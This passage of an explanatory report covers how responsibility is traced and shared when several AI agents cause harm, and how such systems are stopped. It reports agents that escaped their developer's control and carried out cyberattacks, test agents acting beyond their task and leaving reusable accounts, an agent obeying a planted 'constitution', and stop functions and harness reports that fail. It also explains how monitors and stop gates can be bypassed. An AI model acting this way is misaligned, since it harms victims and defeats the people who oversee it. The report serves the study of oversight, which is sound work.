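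3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

or about one time in three.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against this with a placebo. It restores the state before the suspect step and continues the run several times with the corrected action, then does the same with the original action as the placebo. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates. A precise estimate takes many runs. With 20 runs of each kind and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points.

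Another difficulty is that replaying from an early step reruns every later step, so a different outcome may come from new randomness in those later steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) redraws a step from the same agent many times, measures how the range of outcomes shifts and applies a rule to correct for this randomness. *Repairs for Whom?* describes the step this method selects as the latest one with a significant effect. Two careful investigators could therefore name different steps in the same run if one looks for the latest and the other for the earliest.

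Complete reruns are also expensive. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) instead edits the information an agent had when making a single decision and checks whether the agent then decides differently. This isolates the decision, but an investigator still has to show that a different decision would have changed the final outcome.

The investigator also has to restore the environment to its earlier state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether the environment was restored faithfully as a separate question from whether an attribution is correct. Two restored environments can look the same to an agent but differ in a hidden detail, such as a counter that affects a later tool call. Even in a faithful copy, a repair that helps one model may not help another, so the investigator should continue the run with the models that failed.

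Inside a sandbox, careful engineering can solve much of the problem of tracing a failure to one AI system. Tracing is far harder when the run involved a live market or another company's agents, which may have changed since the incident.

### Failures with no decisive step

Suppose the records are complete and every replay is faithful. The search for a decisive step can still fail because there isn't one.

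*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure has a single root cause. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and just one expert marked 56.1% of them. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search places the error at an earlier step than one who would also accept starting with code.

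The experts may have disagreed even if a decisive step exists, because they judged from the logs and some of them may have missed errors that a replay would have confirmed. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators for one step per failure and got better agreement. Before the annotators discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

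In and colleagues also argue that language models do well at attribution when researchers compare their answers with a ranked list of plausible steps. Such a list is useful for debugging, but it is easier to match than a single step, so the good scores don't show that the models can identify one cause.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it relies on the state of the environment rather than opinion. At each point in a failed run, a program tests whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the required result. The step that makes this impossible is the decisive one. Of 596 failures, 66 had a decisive step. In the other 530, the task was still achievable when the run ended. The share with a decisive step was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks.

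Researchers can still label a step in such runs, but only by convention. A rule based only on a step's position could match these labels in up to 96% of cases. On the 66 failures with a verified decisive step, the same rule did no better than chance.

Other runs contain more than one error. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) describes a tool call with a wrong argument name. Correcting the name makes the call work, but reveals that the agent had chosen the wrong tool. If either error alone is enough to cause failure, correcting only one does not rescue the run, so no step counts as decisive under the definition. If the run fails only when both errors occur, correcting either one rescues it. The decisive step is then whichever error came first, even if the later one was worse.

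The two booksellers' price spiral has no decisive step either, although anyone can replay it exactly. If an investigator resets the price to its starting $100 after round 20, it still passes $1 million, but in round 59 instead of round 39. Correcting any single price does not prevent this, but a price ceiling in either program does. The failure comes from the two programs' pricing rules, so better logs or replays will not find a single step that caused it.

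Failures that don't originate in one AI system may be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. An investigator can ask which changes, alone or together, would have prevented the outcome. To assign each contributor a share of the harm, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, a way to divide a joint effect.

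### What one organisation can trace

Tracing works best when one organisation runs every agent, because it can record each agent's inputs, keep copies of the environment and pay for repeated replays with a placebo. It can also use a short list of likely steps, since a developer can check three steps quickly. On short Who&When logs, RecordRoute's top three steps included the labelled one in 77.8% of cases, compared with 34.6% for a random choice.

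Automated judges can be nearly as reliable as people when they can run the code in a sandbox. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that runs code and tests this way to find out why an agent failed a software task. Its agreement with people was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and people's agreement with one another was 0.929. The task was to sort failures into categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the test, which is easier than finding the step that caused a failure in a long run. Access to the sandbox helped some models more than others.

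A developer does not always need to determine which system was at fault. If a new instruction for the booking agent clearly raises the success rate in repeated runs, it is worth adopting even if the chatbot could also have prevented the error.

In a federation, a company can replay its own agent against the messages it recorded from the others. This works well for finding the agent's own faults, but the recorded replies can't change in response to what the agent does. Suppose profnath's owner adds a price ceiling to profnath's program and replays the spiral against bordeebook's recorded prices. Bordeebook's price still climbs to more than $23 million, so the owner may conclude that the ceiling would have made no difference, when in the real market it would have stopped both prices from rising.

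## How can responsibility be divided when several systems caused the effect jointly?

Even when a failure has no decisive step, someone may have to decide how much each system contributed. Computer scientists have proposed several measures of contribution, which can give very different results for the same event. Courts often award victims compensation without using any of these measures.

### Where the but-for test fails

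Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The search for a decisive step in a failed run relies on the same idea.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a harm has more causes than were needed to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose five trading agents each sell a large block of the same share, and any three of the sales are enough to crash the price. If any one agent had held back, the other four would still have caused the crash, so under the test none of the five caused it.

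Another problem is preemption, in which one event causes the harm before a second event can. Chockler and Halpern discuss a standard example in *Responsibility and Blame*, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. The same problem arises if two agents each send a command to delete a database and one command arrives a second before the other.

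Omissions raise a different problem. Suppose a supervising agent should have halted a robot before a worker entered its cell, but never sent the order. Under the but-for test, this omission is a cause, but so is the inaction of everyone else who could have stopped the robot, including people who had no reason to be watching. Narrowing the list requires knowing who had a duty to act. Some tracing tools have the opposite problem. They delete logged events one at a time to find which ones mattered, so they miss an order that was never sent because it isn't in the log.

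### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles these cases better. It requires a model of the incident, with a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each depends on the others. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
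- There is a contingency, meaning some setting of the other events, under which the outcome depends on this event.
- The event includes nothing superfluous. If Suzy threw a rock and sneezed, only the throw is a cause.

Suzy's throw meets the second condition because, if Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on her throw. The outcome would likewise have depended on Billy's throw if Suzy had not thrown. But the full definition also requires that, under the contingency, the event still produce the outcome when the intermediate steps are held as they actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives Billy's throw, so his throw does not qualify.

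This only works if the model has separate variables for throwing and hitting. In a cruder model that records only who threw, both children count as causes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that verdicts depend on the model and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better instead of about the meaning of "cause". But a model can leave out the real cause. Halpern gives the example of a lung cancer model with no variable for smoking, which could never be used to identify smoking as a cause. Likewise, an investigator who doesn't know that two office assistants share a calendar cannot find that the calendar mattered.

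Halpern also limits his account to models without feedback, in which no two variables affect each other. The two booksellers' prices affected each other, but an investigator can avoid this loop by treating each seller's pricing rule as one variable with two settings, with or without a price ceiling. Since a ceiling in either rule would have stopped the spiral, both rules are causes.

### Degrees of responsibility

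Being an actual cause is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of responsibility,

degree = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one more switch changed the result, so each vote has degree 1/6.

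The same method applies to the five trading agents, A, B, C, D and E. When all five sell, the crash does not depend on A. It still doesn't if B holds back, because sales by C, D and E are enough to cause it. If B and C both hold back, only A, D and E sell, and the crash depends on A. Two other events had to change for this to happen, so k is 2 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. By symmetry, the other four agents have the same degree.

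More generally, suppose n agents act and any t of them are enough to cause the harm. An agent becomes decisive when exactly t agents act, so n − t others have to change, and

degree = 1 / (n − t + 1).

An agent's degree of responsibility can become very small in large groups. If it takes 60% of the agents to cause a crash, the degree is 1/3 for five agents, 1/21 for fifty and 1/201 for five hundred. The crash may be just as severe in all three cases.

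A firm could lower each agent's degree of responsibility by splitting the same trades among more agents. An investigator can guard against this by treating each firm as one component, but that can change the result considerably. Suppose agents A, B and C belong to one firm, and D and E to another. The first firm's three sales were enough to cause a crash, and the second firm's two were not. If each firm sells either everything or nothing, the first has degree 1 and the second has degree 0, even though D and E each have degree 1/3 when the investigator counts agents separately.

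Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew before acting. Suppose A's owner thought it equally likely that two or four other agents would sell. A's degree of responsibility would be 1 if two others sold and 1/3 if four did, so the owner's degree of blame is the average, 2/3. A court could use what the owner should have known instead of what she believed.

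Some evidence suggests that degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgements. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to judge individual members of a group that had to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each person's count was from the correct number. But people may judge AI agents differently, especially when there are hundreds of them.

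### Shares that add up

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they can't be used as shares of a loss. Each of the five trading agents has a degree of 1/3, so charging each agent's owner a third of the loss would collect 5/3 of it. The Shapley value, from game theory, always divides the total exactly.

An agent's Shapley value is the harm that its arrival adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the trading example, the third agent to join always causes the crash. Five agents can join in 120 different orders, and each agent comes third in 24 of them, so each has a Shapley value of 24/120, or 1/5.

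The method also works when contributions differ. Suppose one company's agent, A, would have caused a $10 million loss alone, another company's agent, B, would have caused none alone, and together they caused a $120 million loss. If A joins first, it adds $10 million and B adds $110 million. If B joins first, it adds nothing and A adds $120 million. Averaged over the two orders, A's share is $65 million and B's is $55 million.

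The calculation needs an estimate of the harm that every possible group of agents would have caused on its own, although most of these groups never acted without the other agents. A simulation can supply the estimates, but then the shares of responsibility are only as reliable as the simulation.

| Case | Does any agent pass the but-for test? | Degree of responsibility, each | Shapley value, each |
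|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, both necessary | Yes, both | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two agents, either sufficient | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Five agents, any three sufficient | No | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Five hundred agents, any 300 sufficient | No | 1/201 | 1/500 |

The two pairs of agents have the same Shapley values, although stopping one agent would have prevented the harm only in the pair where both were necessary. An engineer who wants to know whether one repair would have been enough should therefore use the but-for test or the degree of responsibility. Shapley values are suited to dividing a bill, which requires shares that add up to the total.

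Neither measure is enough to decide who deserves punishment. If one of two necessary agents belongs to a careful owner and the other to a reckless one, both agents get the same number. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a moral and political decision about whether the purpose is to prevent harm, compensate for it or punish it.

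### An audit record built for disputes

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies degrees of responsibility to groups of AI agents that control machines. After a factory accident, the robot's maker, the software supplier and the factory's operator each have a reason to blame the others. Ordinary logs may not settle the dispute, because nobody can prove who wrote each entry or whether any are missing.

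In Audita, which Du and Chen presented in August 2026, every agent signs its messages with a private cryptographic key. Each message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect its author intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that anyone who later alters or deletes one leaves a trace. After an incident, the software analyses the record in three stages:

1. The "production gate" removes commands whose intended effect never occurred or never reached the harmful outcome. A deletion command that arrived after the database was already gone would drop out here.
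2. The software looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grades them by size. It also counts an order that nobody sent, if someone had a duty to send it.
3. The software reruns the incident without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

The grading uses a later version of Halpern's definition, in which a cause can be a set of events. For the trading agents, any three sales form such a set, because removing them leaves only two. Each of the three then gets a grade of 1/3, the same as before.

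Audita also compares each agent's conduct with a list of duties agreed in advance. It can therefore report that an agent helped cause the harm without breaking a duty, or broke a duty without affecting the harm.

Du and Chen tested the method on teams of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, with some injected faults. They measured each method's error against the correct degrees of responsibility, where 0 is a perfect match. A language model that read the log had an error of 0.589, and Shapley values had an error of 0.223. A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the problems had an error of 0.159.

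In 138 of the 145 failures, the wrong result came from both a solver's mistake and the agent that was supposed to combine the solvers' answers properly. Naming only the solver as the cause would have left out the other agent.

They also built a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents, with causal structures based on 42 public accident records. Audita recovered the exact degrees of responsibility. In 300 simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, it assigned no blame, while language models assigned blame every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

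These results are weaker evidence that Audita divides responsibility fairly. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with Chockler and Halpern's measure, adjusted for duties, and Audita uses the same adjusted measure. A perfect score therefore shows that the software applies the measure correctly. Without the adjustment for duties, Audita's error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408, worse than that of Shapley values. When Du and Chen changed the list of duties but kept the facts of the incidents the same, the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases, so whoever writes the list has a large influence on who appears culpable.

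### What the record cannot establish

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that the operator can rerun the agents exactly, which requires fixed model weights and controlled computing conditions. With commercial models on a provider's servers, repeated reruns give only statistical evidence. The second is that nobody has stolen an agent's signing key, although Audita allows for a malicious agent that signs with its own key. The third is that the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.

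The assumption about the recorded channel is the hardest to meet when behaviour is emergent. In an experiment, Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, and 0.157 of responsibility became invisible. Audita did not shift the missing responsibility onto other agents, so it did not overstate anyone's role. Trading agents influence one another through prices, and office assistants may do so through a calendar. An operator can add such channels to the record only after realising they matter.

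An agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that, where such honest errors are possible, no test based only on the record, even a complete one, can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. They choose to protect the rule-following agents.

The choice is awkward for emergent harm. If all five trading agents stayed within their limits, Audita would give each a degree of 1/3 and find none of them culpable. It could find someone culpable for the crash only if the list of duties assigned someone to watch total sales.

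Separating involvement from culpability also protects agents from being framed. A malicious agent can do harm only when another agent sends its usual message, which makes the innocent agent's message a real cause of the harm. In 600 tests of such attacks, Audita always detected the victim's involvement but never classified the victim as culpable, and it identified the attacker.

Audita also cannot handle harm that builds up gradually without a definite event, such as when two sellers keep prices high for years. Large groups are difficult too, because each additional suspect doubles the computing time. Du and Chen put the practical limit at about eight suspects for an answer within a second. If the doubling continued, twenty suspects would take more than an hour and forty about 136 years. Grouping identical agents could save much of this time, as it does in the trading example.

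### How courts manage without exact shares

Courts have long dealt with joint harm, and they often do not need exact shares of responsibility. In American legal scholarship, Richard Wright's NESS test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. For example, if sales by A, B and C were together enough to crash a price, but sales by B and C alone were not, then A's sales were a cause. Du and Chen show that their analysis agrees with this test whenever additional actions can only make the harm more likely.

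Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full compensation from any party liable for the harm. That party can then claim contributions from the others, and only at that stage do exact shares matter. If one of five liable companies is bankrupt, the other four cover its share and the victim is still paid. The rule can be harsh on a rich company that played a small part, and many American states have restricted it. In California, defendants are jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

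Sometimes only one of several careless parties caused the harm, and the victim cannot show which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and at least one shot hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he had not caused the injury. This doctrine, called alternative liability, could help if two companies' agents both carelessly sent a deletion command and nobody could tell from the logs which command arrived first. It would not help divide responsibility among the five trading agents, because their contributions are already known.

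Market-share liability extends this idea to larger groups. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman harmed by a drug her mother took during pregnancy could not identify the manufacturer. The same court allowed her to sue companies that had made a substantial share of the drug, each liable in proportion to its market share. Those companies had sold essentially the same product, whereas AI systems usually differ too much for sales to indicate the risk each one created. The doctrine would fit better if many companies offered copies of the same open model and the victim could not find out whose copy was involved.

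The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The product must still be defective, and a court deciding whether it is must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely only on how its system behaves in isolation.

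The directive also makes it easier to prove a case involving a complex system. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed.

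Many emergent harms still fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not damage to property or data used only professionally, or purely financial losses such as those from a market crash. A family could claim if two assistants together deleted its photographs, but not if pricing programs overcharged it. Companies cannot claim at all. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

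### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco state court on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by a state over cyberattacks that the company's models carried out on their own.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

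About 700 agents took part in the July attack, but the state does not try to divide responsibility among them. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This avoids the problem that each agent's share may be small, because the attack would not have happened without the company's test, even if no single agent was necessary. The state can make this argument because one company ran all of the agents. It would be much harder to make if they had belonged to hundreds of unrelated owners.

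In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI could use this point to argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. The point could also hurt the company, because a problem that every laboratory knew about is easier to foresee. Much depends on when OpenAI and the others learned of it.

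None of the remedies the state seeks requires the court to calculate how much any agent contributed. The state wants restitution, the surrender of any profits, and a court order to end the alleged violations and nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, but California courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. Either way, an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

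### Mandatory provenance

Other cases will involve several companies, and a court will need evidence about each one. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and operators should have to keep detailed records of how an outcome came about. These records would cover what every model, tool and agent contributed, and what the company behind each component could have foreseen. They also want monitoring during a task, so that someone can intervene before the damage is done.

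They propose to measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm given what happened) − P(harm without that party's decisions).

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Foreseeability is judged by what a well-informed party in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to investigate. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have prevented the harm and failed to, such as certifiers or standards bodies.

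This formula has the same weakness as the but-for test. Removing any one of the five trading agents leaves the probability of a crash at 1, so κ is 1 − 1 = 0 for each. All the responsibility then passes to institutions. That may be reasonable on a stock exchange, whose operator can limit trading, but in an open environment there may be no institution with that authority. Replacing κ with the degree of responsibility or the Shapley value would solve the mathematical problem, but not the lack of a responsible institution.

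In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues trained monitors that recognised failing runs from their early steps much better than chance. The monitors are useful for stopping a run in time, but they do not measure anyone's causal contribution, because a warning sign need not be a cause. In one example, web-browsing runs that included a misdirected search had an estimated 51% risk of failure. Hu and colleagues assign part of the responsibility for such a search to the developer of the search skill, who they say had not specified its limits. That conclusion requires a judgement about the developer's duties, which the monitor cannot make.

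Hu and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records cost money and could favour large companies, but argue that lack of trust is a greater obstacle to the use of agents. They may be right, but small developers would still have to pay for the records. The cost also depends on how much the law requires. Signing and storing messages is fairly cheap. The paper's conditions for deployment also include checking every combination of components that might be active together, which would cost far more.

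A narrower rule would require signed records of each agent's messages and actions, naming the person or organisation responsible for it. This would give courts much of the evidence they need at a lower cost. A company could protect trade secrets by committing to a sealed record and disclosing only the relevant part after an incident. The rule would still miss influence through channels that nobody thought to record.

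Another objection is that communities will disagree about how to weigh legal, professional and moral duties. Hu and colleagues want each field to choose its own weights and publish them, so that people can challenge them. This is better than hiding the weights inside a formula, but it may not settle a dispute between two companies that published different weights before their agents interacted.

### Design choices, fault and strict liability

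Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts should trace responsibility through the choices people made when they built and used a system. A court would examine what the system was designed to achieve, which risks it could predict and what safeguards it had. The findings would be evidence of the human developer's intentions, foresight and care, since the AI system cannot be sued. The court would then draw a graph of how developers, operators, users and AI systems influenced one another, and weigh each connection.

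The approach can distinguish between people who contributed to the same harm. Most of the responsibility falls on the user if they deliberately defeat sound safeguards, and on the developer if an ordinary request triggers harm because the safeguards were known to be weak. Cases like Ash, the agent that followed a planted "constitution", are less clear, because the researcher who planted it had neither chosen the agent's permissions nor trained the model behind it. Shapira and colleagues consider responsibility for such downstream harms unresolved.

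Mukherjee and Chang also apply their method to lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the US government, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to recommend rents above the competitive level. This case has specific design choices to examine, including the use of competitors' data and features that discouraged landlords from departing from the recommendations. In November 2025, a court gave preliminary approval to settlements worth $141.8 million with 27 landlords. Fault would be harder to find in the case of the two UCB sellers, which kept prices high in a simulation without sharing any confidential data.

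Mukherjee and Chang's approach makes liability depend on fault. They would hold nobody liable for an emergent behaviour if a reasonable developer could not have predicted it and weak safeguards did not make it possible. They want to protect careful developers from paying for unpredictable behaviour, and they acknowledge that novel emergent behaviour may be difficult to trace to specific design choices.

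Under strict liability, a party pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. The main objection is that this punishes careful companies. A developer can test its own agent thoroughly and still be unable to predict how someone else's agent will respond. If liability is also joint, the developer might have to pay for the whole loss. Small developers may then leave the market or be unable to buy insurance, and companies may avoid connecting their systems in useful ways.

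The objection is strong, but a fault-based rule also puts the loss on a careful party, because the victim bears it when every company took reasonable care and none is liable. Victims usually know less about the systems than the companies do and have less power to change them. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for dangerous interactions that no regulation or industry standard yet covers.

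The choice is less stark because what counts as foreseeable can change. After the booksellers' price spiral, it is hard to argue that nobody could expect two pricing programs to drive each other's prices up. A court could expect a company to know about published incidents and to test its system together with any others it can access. Mukherjee and Chang would also hold a developer responsible for risks that its own AI system had identified in its logs. Under such a standard, companies could use "emergent" as an excuse less and less often.

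The EU directive is a compromise between fault and strict liability. The victim does not have to prove carelessness, but a product is not defective if it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

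When no company could have prevented a harm alone, lawmakers could treat compensating the victim separately from dividing the loss among the companies. The victim would collect the full amount from any company involved, and careful companies could then recover what they paid from careless ones. If all of them had been careful, they could divide the loss by Shapley value, or by a simpler formula agreed in advance, and insure against their shares. Companies in a federation could include such a formula in their shared rules, but companies with no prior agreement whose agents meet on the open web would need a law to set it.

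## Does switching systems off end behaviour that several of them produce?

Switching off one system can end a joint behaviour but leave its effects in place. Suppose bordeebook's owner had switched off its pricing program when the book about flies peaked at $23,698,655.93. The spiral would have ended at once because it needed both programs, but bordeebook's listing would have stayed at that price. Profnath's program would have kept its own price just below that, at about $23.66 million, until a person corrected bordeebook's listing.

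Shutdown still has an advantage over auditing and tracing, because an operator who can stop every system involved doesn't have to find out which of them is at fault. That advantage shrinks when the operator can stop only some of them.

### What a stop has to achieve

An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a hypothetical AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

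Now suppose the agent is one of three. The first checks invoices, the second sends payment orders to the bank, and the third looks for unpaid invoices and starts new agents to deal with them. The bank takes a day to confirm each payment. In the meantime, the third agent treats the invoice as unpaid, and the company pays some suppliers twice. To end this, the company has to do five things:

1. Find every participant, including the agents that the third one has started.
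2. Reach each of them before it sends another order.
3. Halt its actions, including any already under way.
4. Recall or account for the orders that the bank has received but not carried out.
5. Prevent a restart. If the company stops only the second agent, the third will find more unpaid invoices and start a replacement.

The company controls its own agents, but it needs the bank's help to recall an order. Access can also be a problem at the second step. Gulf News points out that a provider controls its own service but not copies of a model that other people run.

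Preventing the behaviour from restarting may also require removing what the agents left behind. Scientific American reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents sometimes acted outside the scope of their task, including by leaving accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The tests recorded only 19 out-of-scope actions of all kinds, in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. But an operator who replaces every agent and keeps the old accounts, files and memories may also keep what caused the problem, such as the empty contact file in the AI Village.

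### Do stop functions work?

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's loop and provides functions to pause it, cancel it or set a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these functions prevent further effects in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

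Khan built small workflows with ordinary functions in place of a language model, so each test would run the same way every time. Every action wrote a log entry when it took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, such as an action that took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. All six frameworks failed at least one test.

| Function | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
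|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | The run's sensitive actions wait for the decision | In all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, a parallel action could take effect during the pause |
| Resume after approval | Each action happens once | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause; three other frameworks did not |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens after the cancellation | In all six, some actions already under way still took effect |
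| Time limit | Nothing more happens after the deadline | Three frameworks let late actions through, one kept the operator waiting until the late action had finished, and two did neither |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan did not count it in the approval test. In the other frameworks, the pause stopped the branch that was awaiting approval while parallel branches continued. A faster human decision would not have helped, because the parallel action took effect before anyone could respond.

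Khan repeated the approval test with four language models on tasks chosen because they were likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, with rates ranging from zero for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the problem would have been much rarer. The tests therefore show a weakness in the frameworks but not how often it causes harm in practice. They used versions from mid-2026, which developers may have changed since.

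Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must admit each action before it can take effect. With the gate, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took only about a millisecond longer. The gate works only if no action can bypass it, which is hard to ensure when the agents have different owners. A company can place its own payment agent behind a gate, but not the bank's systems or a competitor's agents.

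A report that a stop has succeeded can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A user interrupted a 30-second command, and the harness immediately reported that it had aborted it. In all three trials, the command still ran to the end. An operator who believed such a report might start repairing records while the agent's command was still changing them.

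The best time to stop an agent depends on what it is doing. The framework in CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* lets developers cancel an agent immediately, after the model's current response, or after its current tool calls. If waiting takes too long, the framework switches to immediate cancellation. It may be safer to let a payment agent finish its current call so that the company knows whether the money has gone, but an agent that is deleting files by mistake should stop immediately.

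### Stopping everything a fault has reached

Stopping an agent that sent a faulty message may come too late if other agents have already acted on it. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured this in a smart home. A planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry, and the assistant used the schedule to control a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule.

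In one set of runs, the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, the lamp had typically carried out seven faulty commands, and 13 more would follow if nobody intervened. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the whole team behind the assistant prevented all 13 but left users without answers. Blocking every device command also protected the lamp, but it stopped the automation agent's ten legitimate commands too.

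Zhan and colleagues' software records which agent read what. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, the software uses this record to trace where the output went and stops only what it reached. It prevented all 13 lamp commands and preserved all ten commands from the automation agent. Cancelling a queue of pending commands would have prevented far fewer actions. In the team's other test workflows, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions when the alarm came, and the other 75 depended on work not yet done.

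A stop also has to arrive in time. The first preventable lamp command came about 7.6 seconds after the alarm. In the main tests, 99% of control messages to the busiest site took at most 2.3 seconds. That is fast enough for a lamp, but trading programs could do a lot of damage in that time.

The software also has a more selective setting that removes the assistant's permission to control the lamp but lets it keep talking to users. In those runs, the assistant gave about 33 answers affected by the faulty schedule. Zhan and colleagues had chosen to protect devices but not answers, and a selective stop protects only what the operator lists.

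Their method assumes that all traffic passes through the software, that misbehaving agents don't adapt to evade it, and that an alarm identifies where the fault began. The last assumption may not hold for emergent harm. In the booksellers' spiral, every price followed its seller's rule, so there was no faulty output to start from.

### How many systems to remove

If a harm needs any t of n agents, an operator has to stop n − t + 1 of them to prevent it, leaving only t − 1. For the five trading agents, any three of which could crash the price, this means stopping three. If it takes 300 out of 500 agents, the operator has to stop 201. The number to stop is the reciprocal of each agent's degree of responsibility, which was 1/3 and 1/201 in these cases, so stopping one agent achieves less when each is less responsible by this measure.

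Some harms depend on how agents are connected rather than on a fixed number of participants. For example, a harmful instruction can spread from agent to agent through chains of contacts. A standard model from network theory shows that these chains can be hard to break by removing agents.

In the model, every pair in a very large group has the same small chance of being in contact, independently of all the others. Let c be the average number of contacts per agent. If c is well above 1, most agents belong to a single connected core. Suppose the operator removes a fraction f of the agents at random. Each survivor then has

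c(1 − f)

contacts left on average. As long as this number is above 1, each newly reached agent leads on average to more than one other, and a large core survives. The core breaks up only when c(1 − f) falls below 1, which means

f > 1 − 1/c.

With ten contacts per agent, the operator has to remove more than 90% of the agents to break up the connected core. In a group of 1,000, the model predicts that removing 500 would leave about 497 of the other 500 in the core. Removing 800 would leave about 159 of the remaining 200 in it.

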